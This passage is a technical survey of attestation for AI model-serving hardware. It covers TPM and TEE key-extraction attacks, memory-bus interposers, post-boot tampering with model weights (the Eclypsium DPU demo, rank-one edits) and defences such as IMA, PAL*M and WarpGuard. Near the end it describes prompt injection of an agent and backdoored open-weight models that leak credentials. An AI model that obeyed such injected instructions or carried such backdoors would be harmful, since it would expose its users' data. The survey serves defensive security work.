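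*Hello Again* (2026) describes another way to attack PINs on firmware TPMs. These TPMs keep their state, including the count of wrong guesses, in the board's flash chip. An attacker who restored an old copy would also restore the old count and could keep guessing, so Intel and AMD use counters in the chip to detect this. The researchers built a circuit board that sits between the flash chip and the rest of the machine. They found a weakness in AMD's use of the counters that does not depend on any flaw in the flash chip. The weakness they found in Intel's makes an attack easier on Winbond flash chips that leak the counter's key.

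Two papers from the same Berlin group reached different conclusions about which type of TPM is better. In 2023, *faulTPM* recommended separate chips for most purposes, because nobody had extracted the full contents of one. In 2025, *Not Discrete Enough* argued that TPMs integrated into the processor are safer, because separate chips are so cheap to reset. A PIN removes the main advantage of an integrated TPM, so the choice depends partly on whether someone can type one, as a laptop's owner can. Nobody is there to type a PIN when a server restarts unattended, so an integrated TPM is the better choice for such servers unless the operator can keep attackers away from the board.

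### Flaws in shared TPM code

Many manufacturers base their TPMs on reference code from the Trusted Computing Group, so a flaw in that code can affect several products. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) describes two flaws that researchers at Intel found. Exploiting either one requires privileged access to the TPM's commands, which an intruder with administrator rights may have.

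The flaws undermine the test that a certificate authority uses to confirm that an attestation key is in a genuine TPM. In this test, the authority encrypts a secret to the TPM's endorsement key, and only that TPM should be able to decrypt it.

- CVE-2026-6727 lets an attacker learn from the time that decryption takes. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026), it affects all versions of the reference code up to one from 2025.
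- CVE-2026-6726 leaks information that can help an attacker obtain a certificate for a false key.

Once an attacker has such a certificate, every later check succeeds, and the verifier accepts the register values as genuine. AMD and Intel confirmed that their products were affected. When CERT/CC revised its notice on 12 August, the status of most other suppliers was still unknown.

Suppliers have included the corrections in updates. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) also covers fleets in which some TPMs may still be vulnerable. One option it gives is to switch to elliptic-curve endorsement keys, which do not use the flawed RSA code. Updating a TPM does not revoke a certificate that an attacker has already obtained, so a company that suspects an attacker has one has to revoke its old attestation certificates and issue new ones after the update.

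## Laboratory attacks on attestation keys in processors

The release of the decryption key for model weights usually depends on a report that a processor signs about a confidential virtual machine, so the processor's signing key is an even better target than a TPM's. In 2025 and 2026, researchers obtained such keys from Intel server processors by attaching cheap equipment to the server's memory, and from AMD server processors using only software.

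### What one stolen key allows

Suppose an intruder has stolen the signing key of one genuine processor and wants the data key D from the earlier key-release example. On an ordinary computer, without a confidential virtual machine, they write a report containing the current nonce, the approved measurement 3f9a and a public key they have just created, and sign it with the stolen key. The certificate chain passes because the manufacturer certified that key, and the revocation check passes because nobody has noticed the theft. The key server encrypts D to the intruder's public key, and the intruder recovers D and decrypts the weights.

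With a stolen attestation key, an intruder can sign any number of reports claiming any software. Closer inspection of such a report would not help the verifier, because a healthy machine could have produced the same one. A cuckoo attack, by contrast, requires a healthy machine to answer each challenge. An intruder with a stolen key still cannot choose the chip's identity, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to one chip.

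How exposed an attestation key is depends on where the processor keeps it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave holds a machine key that Intel has certified, and uses it to vouch for another key, with which the Quoting Enclave signs reports. Both programs run in SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, which protects a single program instead of a virtual machine, so their secrets are stored encrypted in the server's main memory. AMD's chips sign reports in a separate security processor, so someone who watches main memory does not see AMD's attestation key.

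### Why encrypted memory leaked

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt the memory of a confidential virtual machine with

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

This encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose "yes" at one address encrypts to a7 and "no" to 3c. Someone watching the wires between processor and memory cannot decrypt either value, but once they have worked out which ciphertext stands for which answer, they can recognise every later "yes" or "no" at that address.

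Code that computes a signature reads entries from a table, and a secret number chosen for that signature determines which entries it reads. An observer who recognises the encrypted entries learns the secret number and can compute the signing key from it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

Intel's earlier SGX for PCs resisted such attacks because it mixed in a value that changed with every write:

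ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)

It also detected memory that someone had altered or replaced with an older copy, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to cover a terabyte on servers. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons.

### Four attacks on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Keysight (2025) describes two attacks that used an interposer on older DDR4 memory: WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham. TEE.fail followed within weeks and works on DDR5, the current type. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another DDR5 attack in September 2026.

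| Attack | Equipment and cost | Processors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Interposer that only reads, and a logic analyser; under $1,000 | Intel third-generation Xeon | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Interposer that redirects addresses; about $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 | Reading and writing SGX's protected memory; replaying encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | Interposer that only reads, and an old logic analyser; under $1,000 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation key; secret keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
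| DDRop | Interposer that discards writes; under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX (Intel's confidential virtual machines); AMD SEV-SNP | Forged TDX reports; a more limited effect on AMD |

Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, and defenders of TEEs often argued that only a well-funded laboratory could build one. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's operator already has.

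The attacks are quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes for TEE.fail. These times probably don't include building the equipment.

In the WireTap attack, researchers forged an attestation, joined the test network of a blockchain called Secret and received the network's secret seed. Chuang and colleagues later attacked the same system without forging an attestation. They used the interposer to extract a private key from one machine's protected program, which gave them the master key that all of Secret's validating machines share. Protecting Intel's signing programs better would therefore not be enough, because the interposer can also expose an application's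 own secrets.

AMD's Zen 5 processors have a newer defence called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop someone from reading the signals on the memory bus. Despite this defence, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine. An attacker who did this to a model-serving machine could impersonate the service, but could not use those keys to sign AMD attestation reports.

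Battering RAM shows the weakness of checks that run only at start-up. It follows BadRAM, a 2024 attack that made two addresses refer to the same physical memory. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD responded by checking for such duplicates at boot and recording the check's completion in the attestation report. The Battering RAM board acts as a plain connector during start-up, so the check passes. The attacker then flips a switch, and the board begins redirecting addresses. KU Leuven puts the board's cost at under 50 euros.

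DDRop exploits the missing counter in another way, using a board that makes chosen writes to memory disappear so that the processor later reads an old value. That value still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge reports. Earlier DDR5 boards needed bulky equipment and forced the memory to run more slowly, which an alert operator might notice. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers have released the design and code.

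### GPU work outside any TEE

Chuang and colleagues also used a stolen Intel key against NVIDIA's confidential computing. They attacked dstack, a Phala Network toolkit that runs packaged applications inside TDX virtual machines. They took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while their work ran without TEE protection.

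A verifier relies on the software in the virtual machine to connect a GPU's report to the right server. An attacker who can forge the report about that software can use a real report from a GPU anywhere, so the attack did not require breaking the GPU's key.

The key-release design for a server with eight B200 GPUs appears to be vulnerable in the same way. An intruder could forge the processor's report, collect eight genuine GPU reports containing the current nonce from rented machines, and receive D on a computer that has no GPU. The key server could prevent this by also keeping a list of which processors and GPUs belong together.

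### AMD's versioned keys and the EPYC Milan extraction

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software attack that extracted an attestation key from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. None of the memory-bus attacks extracted an attestation key from an AMD chip.

AMD's earlier technology signed every report with one fixed key per chip, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign a report claiming the newest version. For SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the version. The factory puts a root secret R in each chip's fuses, and the chip computes

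S(255) = R

S(v − 1) = H(S(v))

Firmware with security version v receives only S(v), from which the signing key is derived. If versions ran only from 1 to 3, with S(3) = R, version 2 would receive H(R) and version 1 would receive H(H(R)), where H is a hash function. An attacker who breaks version 1 would have to reverse the hash to sign as version 2, which nobody knows how to do. Newer firmware can easily compute the values for older versions, and AMD allows this on purpose so that a machine can attest under an older version. The real chain repeats this for three layers of updatable code: the security processor's boot loader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode.

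Shen and Qin first had to run their own code on the security processor, which they did through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 and fixed in later firmware. An attacker can still reinstall the old firmware, because the boot ROM is unchangeable and Milan has no rollback protection for the boot loader that follows it. Running code this way gave them only the secret for the lowest version, so up to that point AMD's chain worked as intended.

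They then found that the chip stops later code from reading the fuses that hold R, but not from writing to them. They used that write access to recover R in two independent ways. In one, they made the chip accept their own firmware with version 255, the version that receives R itself.

The attacker needs administrator control of the server and a way to rewrite its firmware chip, which a BMC can provide without anyone opening the case. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with this much control. With R, the attacker can forge reports for every firmware version, including ones AMD has not released yet.

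Requiring a minimum firmware version is the usual defence against known flaws, but it fails on Milan processors because a forger can sign for whichever version the verifier requires. As with a leaked DICE secret, a firmware update cannot repair the chip. A relying party that does not trust the server's administrators should therefore refuse Milan processors, however new the reported firmware is.

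Similarly, Intel's "UpToDate" status is evidence that someone has applied Intel's patches to a machine, but not that the machine's key is still secret. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine with that status, and according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged report with nonsensical measurements also received it.

Shen and Qin reported the fuse weakness to AMD on 8 April. AMD replied three weeks later that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin about the method Shen and Qin used to gain access, calls that method a "legacy attack" that firmware has blocked since 2021. The reply is unconvincing, because the company introduced versioned keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger new versions, and the fuse weakness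 removes that protection.

Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan, and an extra check in AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips blocks the entry point they used. But Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes another attack, from ETH Zurich, that forged attestation reports on Zen 5 using only software and succeeded every time. AMD issued firmware updates. Because the attack does not reveal R, versioned keys should let a verifier that requires the repaired version refuse machines that lack it.

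### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not regard the memory-bus attacks as flaws in their products. Intel says that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against alteration or replay, when an attacker has physical access. It cites its own 2021 publication making the same point, and it declined to issue a vulnerability number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

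The companies stated these limits in advance, so the attacks do not break a promise. The objection is that customers often use the technology for purposes it was not built for. Chuang and colleagues point out that the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. The same problem exists in the cloud, where the untrusted hypervisor operator usually also houses the server.

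How much this matters depends on who holds the machine. At a large cloud company, an attacker would have to carry equipment past guards, fit it to a running server and collect the results, and several people would probably notice. Rezabek and colleagues add that a provider caught carrying out such an attack would lose far more in reputation than it gained. That argument is weaker for a lone technician, who does not bear the company's losses.

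Attestation is weakest when the customer runs another company's secret model on the customer's own machines, as in NVIDIA's reference architecture. The customer owns the building, has unlimited time and may want the weights. NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks, which are the easiest method for the customer, the party the encryption is meant to keep out. A model provider should not treat attestation as protection against such a customer unless someone else controls the premises.

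Chip makers sometimes address attacks that they consider outside their threat models. Besides the boot-time check, AMD has issued firmware fixes for at least one other such issue, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Intel recommends a mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that adds cryptographic integrity checks to memory. This helps against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, but would not stop someone from recognising repeated ciphertext.

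### Controlled premises and registers of known machines

Guards, locked racks and inspections can prevent interposer attacks, because someone has to fit the board by hand. But a remote verifier cannot tell from an attestation report whether the server is in a guarded data centre or somewhere unguarded.

A register of known machines lets a verifier reject reports forged with a key stolen from a machine outside the register. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that owns a server reads the processor's unique identifier at installation and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the chip named in the evidence has such a certificate. A forger who stole a key from their own server can forge a report for any software, but the manufacturer's certificate still names that server's chip, which is not in the register. The extra check took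 about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The owner can also revoke a compromised machine without waiting for the chip maker.

Several schemes do something similar.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company, using a signing key that AMD issues to it | AMD only, and meant for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
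| Data Center Execution Assurance (Rezabek and colleagues) | The data centre's operator, through a TPM | Depends on the TPM; reading it takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, after members inspect the machine and vote | Slow and costly for large fleets |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation, for Intel, AMD and Arm processors | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

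An AI developer with its own servers does not need the shared schemes, because it can list its processors just as it would list its TPM keys. A developer that rents servers depends on its cloud company. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro sign statements that a machine is theirs. Google had no such statement for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines when the essay appeared, although work on one was reportedly under way.

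A register does not help if the stolen key comes from a machine on it. Physical security makes such a theft unlikely with interposer attacks, but not with the Milan attack, because a remote intruder with administrator rights could extract R from a listed server. Milan servers on the register therefore also need strict control over firmware changes and BMC access.

### Short-lived keys and new memory encryption

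Milan's root secret lasts as long as the chip, and Intel's machine key changes only when the platform's security version changes or the owner resets the machine's SGX identity. An owner can still limit how long a stolen credential is useful by giving its register certificates a lifetime of a week and renewing them only for machines that staff have checked. A thief would then lose access when the certificate lapsed.

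Secret Network's machines shared a master key, so one captured machine exposed the whole network. A developer that deploys the same model at 20 sites takes a comparable risk, since a successful attack at any one of them would give the attacker the weights.

Better memory encryption would remove the cause of these attacks. It would have to encrypt the same data differently each time it is written, which would defeat TEE.fail, and detect stale data, which would defeat DDRop. A counter for every block of memory can do both, but the processor has to store and check the counters, which is difficult with a terabyte of memory. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on this. They also report that Intel says no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine, so existing servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

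### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND proposed SL5 sites for running trained models, which it called secure inference data centres. The design restricts physical access and limits what any one compromised part can reach. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and controls some of the connections with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND also calls for formal proofs of the protocols that carry data between the parts, and for components with as few features as possible, because every extra feature has to be verified.

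Such a site depends less on any single attestation key. Someone who forged a report from outside would still need a connection to a machine that holds the weights, and someone fitting an interposer would have to get into the building. An insider with permission to open the servers remains a danger, so the site also needs rules such as requiring two people present for maintenance.

The fixed software and limited connectivity rule out most commercial services, so RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It urges operators to begin detailed design and prototyping. The proposal uses proven parts but has not been tested as a whole.

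## Experiments on changes after start-up

A validly signed attestation report covers only what the server has measured, and most servers take their measurements before they begin useful work. NVIDIA describes attestation of a confidential workload as typically happening once, at start-up, after which the workload receives its keys. If an intruder alters the server later, the next start-up check may be weeks away.

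### A server that passes at 09:00 and changes at 09:05

Suppose a server that runs a model restarts in the morning, and an intruder already has a way to write to its memory.

| Time | Event | What a verifier would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The server starts with the approved boot loader, 3f9a | The expected register values |
| 09:01 | The key server releases D, and the server loads the weights into GPU memory | The same values |
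| 09:05 | The intruder overwrites some of the weights in memory | The same values |
| 09:06 | Users begin to get altered answers | The same values |
| 09:30 | The verifier sends a new nonce | The same values, with a fresh signature |
| 11:00 | The server restarts and reloads the weights from disk | The same values |

The 09:30 check passes because nothing extended the TPM's registers at 09:05. The restart at 11:00 repairs the model but erases the altered weights, so an investigator who arrives at noon needs a record the server made while it was running.

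An intruder who controls the disk can also exploit a shorter gap before code runs, by swapping a file after a program has checked it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The H100's start-up processor avoids it by copying firmware and then verifying the copy. Copying first does not help at 09:05, because the server did load the approved weights.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

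In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a change after start-up on an NVIDIA computing platform. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), NVIDIA was a partner in the work. Lyngaas first reported it for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026).

The attack used direct memory access, which lets a card in a server read and write memory without involving the main processor. The card was a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles networking and storage for the server. According to the CNN report carried by Scripps News, the attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches either the DPU or the BMC, and someone must have disabled certain security settings. Flaws in BMC firmware, such as the 18 that an NVIDIA team found in one common package, can provide this access.

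From the DPU, the attacker could read and modify code and data in the server's memory, including the model's weights. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on the tampered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

NVIDIA replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of", and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack path. These protections restrict which parts of memory each card can reach, so they were presumably among the disabled settings, though the CNN report does not name them. Eclypsium answered that such controls work only if operators configure and use them properly. The two statements are compatible, because protections that block the attack on a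 correctly configured server may be off on the servers operators actually run. Neither company said in these exchanges how many servers have the protections off.

Eclypsium sells firmware protection, so it has an interest in the result, but two outside hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. The target is new, since earlier attackers who could write to memory usually wanted passwords or control of the operating system, while this attack changed a model's answers and left the software alone. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the Eclypsium report as adding that a subtle change could lead a code-writing model to weaken certificate checks or choose an unsafe software package.

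### Other ways to change weights in memory

An attacker does not need a DPU if they can run code on the server itself, which Geller describes as the easiest target. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe a test at the security company Stealthium in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. They used rank-one model editing, which changes one table of weights W to

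W′ = W + u·vᵀ

where v picks out the inputs to affect and u sets the change in the result. In a toy case, let W be the 2×2 identity table, which returns every input unchanged, with u = (0, 3) and v = (1, 0). The input (1, 0) now gives (1, 3), but the input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). A real edit is less clean, but the principle explains how an attacker can corrupt one subject and leave most other answers alone. An operator who tested the model on general questions might find nothing wrong.

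Stealthium's sensor traces each program that runs on the GPU back to the Python code that launched it, and the company is researching a way to detect the weight changes themselves. Stealthium sells the sensor and ran the test itself. Such a sensor would probably miss an edit made through a DPU, because no Python code on the server launches a program in that case.

Random damage is easier to cause and to notice. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that researchers at the University of Toronto cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. They used Rowhammer, which reads one row of memory so often that neighbouring rows lose charge and change value.

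NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory against Rowhammer, but the group's latest attack, GPUThor, defeats it on four NVIDIA workstation cards from the Ampere generation, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. The attack lets an ordinary GPU program gain administrator rights on the machine. With error correction on, it also forces one of the cards to reset about every two hours, which an attentive user would notice. TechRadar found no patch. A program could therefore take over a workstation that had passed every start-up check, without altering its firmware or boot files.

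### What boot attestation would have shown

Start-up attestation would not have detected the weight changes in Eclypsium's tests, because PCRs 0 to 7 do not cover the weights and a card that writes directly to memory does not extend any register. The DPU's or BMC's own signed measurements might have changed if the attacker had altered its firmware to get in, but not if the attacker had logged in with a stolen password.

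Attestation could have exposed the weak settings beforehand. If an administrator turned off memory protection in the firmware menu, PCR 1 may hold a different value, depending on which settings the manufacturer measures. If they turned it off through the Linux kernel's start-up options, the change should appear in the register for those options, which is PCR 12 under systemd. A verifier that reads only PCRs 0 and 7 would miss both changes.

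A key server can also release weights only to servers that have a confidential virtual machine and GPUs in confidential mode. The isolation that keeps the host from reading the weights should also block writes from a DPU. *GuardAIn* proposes a stricter design for AI accelerators without a TEE in the main processor. During inference (running a trained model), the accelerator removes the mappings that would let the host reach its memory. In both designs, attestation proves that the protection is on before any secret arrives.

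NVIDIA also promotes its BlueField DPUs as a way to protect servers. They run security monitoring apart from the server's operating system, so the monitoring continues even if an intruder takes over the server. This helps against an attacker who starts on the server but not against one who starts on the DPU, so an operator should attest the DPU's own firmware and limit who can log in to it.

### Measuring files while Linux runs

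IMA, a Linux feature, continues measured boot into normal operation. Before the system uses a file that IMA's policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a list and extends a PCR, normally PCR 10. A verifier replays the list as it does the firmware's event log. According to *PDRIMA* (2025), researchers proposed IMA in 2004, and a later addition has the machine itself compare each file's hash with a stored good one. This addition corresponds to verified boot.

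IMA becomes useful to a remote verifier when it is combined with repeated attestation. In Keylime, an open-source system that does this, an agent on each server sends the IMA list and a signed TPM report at intervals, and a separate verifier checks them against a policy. Suppose the intruder at 09:05 runs a new program from disk instead of overwriting memory. The kernel records the program's hash before it starts. Even if the program runs for one second and then deletes itself, the entry is still there at the next check, because nobody can remove a value from a PCR. A longer interval between checks doesn't prevent the program from being recorded, but it gives the program more time to steal something before the verifier checks the list.

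*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) found that IMA did not noticeably slow compilation of the Linux kernel, a job that opens many files and runs many small programs. The policy covered every file that the system executed and every file that the administrator account read, and the researchers made the test harder by running the whole job as the administrator. Keylime detected policy violations less than a second after receiving the evidence. It could then revoke the server's network and disk keys, which isolates the server but cannot recall data that has already left. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes TPM attestation to stop cheating in Linux games, reports about 12 seconds for a first Keylime check and under three seconds for each later one.

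Accuracy is the larger problem. *PRA-TLS* cites an experiment in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail verification, as also happens with start-up measurements. The experiment also found five ways to evade detection by IMA. Generating the policy automatically from current software packages reduces these problems, but the verifier must stay online constantly.

Other limits come from IMA's design. It depends on an uncompromised kernel, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can stop it from recording anything new, although earlier entries survive. Its usual policies also omit some text files that programs read, including files that may hold settings. Most importantly here, it measures files, not memory. *TPM-Attest* notes that neither Keylime nor its own system inspects running memory. The commercial anti-cheat programs in its comparison do, but they must install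 a kernel driver, which adds highly privileged code to the machine they protect.

IMA would catch a malicious Python module saved to disk, provided that the policy covered Python files, but it would not catch Eclypsium's attack. A scheduled restart would do more because it reloads the weights from a file that the server can check, so an attacker would have to repeat the edit after each restart.

### Hashing the model, the data and the answer

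*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies measurement to the work a model does. The system runs on an Intel server with one H100 in confidential mode. When a model answers a single question, software in the confidential virtual machine hashes the question, the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can read) and the answer. It puts these hashes into the field for chosen data in the processor's attestation report, together with a challenge and evidence from the GPU. A regulator who receives the report can check that a particular model produced a particular answer, without seeing the model.

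The same method covers training, fine-tuning and evaluation. A developer could combine a report on fine-tuning with a report on an answer to prove which dataset was used to fine-tune the model that gave the answer.

Large training datasets present a time-of-check problem. They do not fit in protected memory, so the program fetches records from an untrusted disk in random order, and the host could change a record after an initial hash of the whole file. PAL\*M hashes each record as it arrives and multiplies the results:

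MSH = h(r₁) × h(r₂) × h(r₃) × … mod q

where q is very large. In toy numbers, with q = 997 and record hashes 5, 7 and 11, the product is 385 in any order. If the host substitutes a record whose hash is 8 for the one whose hash is 7, the product becomes 440. Since the product ignores order, a host might also hand over record 3 when the program asked for record 2 and return them the other way round later. To expose this, PAL\*M hashes each record together with the position that the program requested.

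This protection is expensive for some jobs. The table gives times for work on BookCorpus, a large collection of text from books.

| Task | Whole dataset in protected memory | Records fetched from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on the full dataset, without PAL\*M | 339.1 minutes | 331.7 minutes |
| The same, with PAL\*M | 339.2 minutes | 577.0 minutes |
| Preparing 1% of the dataset, without PAL\*M | 236.7 seconds | 236.1 seconds |
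| The same, with PAL\*M | 237.7 seconds | 378.6 seconds |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report the overheads in the last column as 42.5% and 37.6%, but they divide the extra time by the longer running time. Measured against the original time, the jobs took about 74% and 60% longer. These are the worst cases, because each record needs little processing. For common operations, the reported overhead is under 11%, and producing the attestation takes about a second. All these figures compare PAL\*M with an ordinary confidential virtual machine, so they leave out the overhead of confidential computing.

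The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin and confirmed its guarantees against an attacker who controls the host and the network. The proof assumes that the processor and GPU isolate memory correctly, and it excludes side channels and physical attacks. Excluding physical attacks matters because the prototype runs on a fifth-generation Xeon, which the TEE.fail attack covers. Someone with a stolen key could sign hashes of any question and answer.

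In the 09:05 example, PAL\*M would detect that an intruder had replaced the weights on disk, because the model's hash would change. Once the weights are loaded, it relies on the confidential virtual machine and GPU to keep them intact, and does not hash them again to check for changes in memory. If that isolation failed, the report would pair the approved model's hash with an altered model's answer.

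### Following the program's path

An intruder can also make approved code run in the wrong order. If a program copies user input into a space too small for it, the excess can overwrite the address the program returns to after the current step, replacing it with one the intruder chose. Every instruction that runs is still part of the approved file, so the file's hash does not change.

Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes as it runs. Before deployment, a verifier builds a graph of the program, with each uninterrupted run of instructions as a point and each permitted jump as a line between points. While the program runs, added code logs the points it reaches, and the verifier rejects any jump that is not in the graph. Such systems have existed for main processors for about a decade. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors are at NVIDIA,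 extends the idea to the GPU and to the moment when the main processor launches a GPU program.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to log individually. NVIDIA's GPUs group threads in sets of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard logs one entry for each set. It also logs which point in the main program launched each GPU program, and with what settings. The researchers list five kinds of attack that a complete system must catch.

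| What the intruder does | What should give it away | Evidence from the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts the program on the main processor | A jump missing from the graph | It collects these logs but does not check them |
| Diverts a program on the GPU | A jump missing from the graph | It detected one reproduced attack |
| Alters a GPU program before launch | An unknown hash | Argument only |
| Launches a different approved GPU program | A hash that is wrong for that launch point | Argument only; a person has to inspect the log |
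| Launches the right program with the wrong thread counts | Settings that differ from the policy | Argument only; a person has to inspect the log |

In the reproduced attack, a GPU program calls a function that adds 1 to a value. A write with an oversized index overwrites the return address and sends the program into a second function, which adds 10. Both functions belong to the approved program, so their code appears in the graph. WarpGuard detected the attack because the graph has no line from the end of the first function to the second.

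The prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots with 8 gigabytes of memory. Logging only function calls made eight image-processing models 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. Logging every point in the graph made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code. On main processors, built-in tracing hardware can bring the slowdown below 5%, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no public equivalent. A data centre that resists losing a few per cent of performance to confidential mode is unlikely to accept even a 1.9-fold slowdown.

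WarpGuard has further limitations as it stands. Its security depends on the operating system and the GPU driver. It keeps its log in GPU memory, where a hijacked program might alter entries before they leave. It cannot handle GPU programs that AI frameworks such as PyTorch generate while they run. The prototype identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash not designed to resist deliberate forgery, so a production version would need a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

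WarpGuard would not detect the change at 09:05 either, because altered weights pass through the same multiplications and the execution path does not change. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data on the GPU from their scope.

### Why approved code can still do harm

The output of a model server can be written as

y = f(w, c, x)

where f is the software, w the weights, c the configuration and x whatever users, documents and websites supply. A start-up measurement identifies f. PAL\*M adds a hash of w and, for each request, of x and y. Even if every hash matches, that proves only which inputs went into which program, and someone still has to judge whether the result is acceptable.

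For the input x, nobody can make that judgement in advance. A verifier can hold a list of approved boot loaders because there are few of them, but no such list exists for questions. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's files reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send those files elsewhere. The agent may obey even though its code, its weights and its path through the program are all as approved. ekr (2026), in a draft paper on AI security policy, notes that an attacker who supplies input to a model can deliberately trigger misbehaviour, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk.

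The configuration c deserves more attention because it can change what approved software does and is small enough to check. It includes a developer's standing instructions to a model, add-on weights for particular tasks, and the list of tools the model may use. On an authorisation server, it includes the key-release policy, which an administrator can edit without changing the server's code. Including c in the measured image, or hashing it separately and comparing the hash with approved values, would expose the edit.

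Weights can carry harmful behaviour from the beginning. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a back door in one of Alibaba's published Qwen models. When triggered in a coding tool, the altered model handed over the project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a back door by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

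Comparing the file's hash with the original developer's would reveal either alteration, however small. It would not reveal a back door that the developer had put there, or any change if the company had recorded its reference value from the altered copy. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, quoted by Help Net Security, describes the limit of tests: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A company that downloads a model therefore needs to check the file against the original developer's signature or hash, then test that same file. Since tests can miss a rare trigger, it should also withhold credentials that the model does not need for its task.

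## Specifications and deployed systems: append-only records of running code

An attestation report covers one start of one machine. The next restart clears the TPM registers that the report is based on, along with the event log. After that, an investigator can study the earlier start only if someone saved the evidence on another machine.

### What to save from each start

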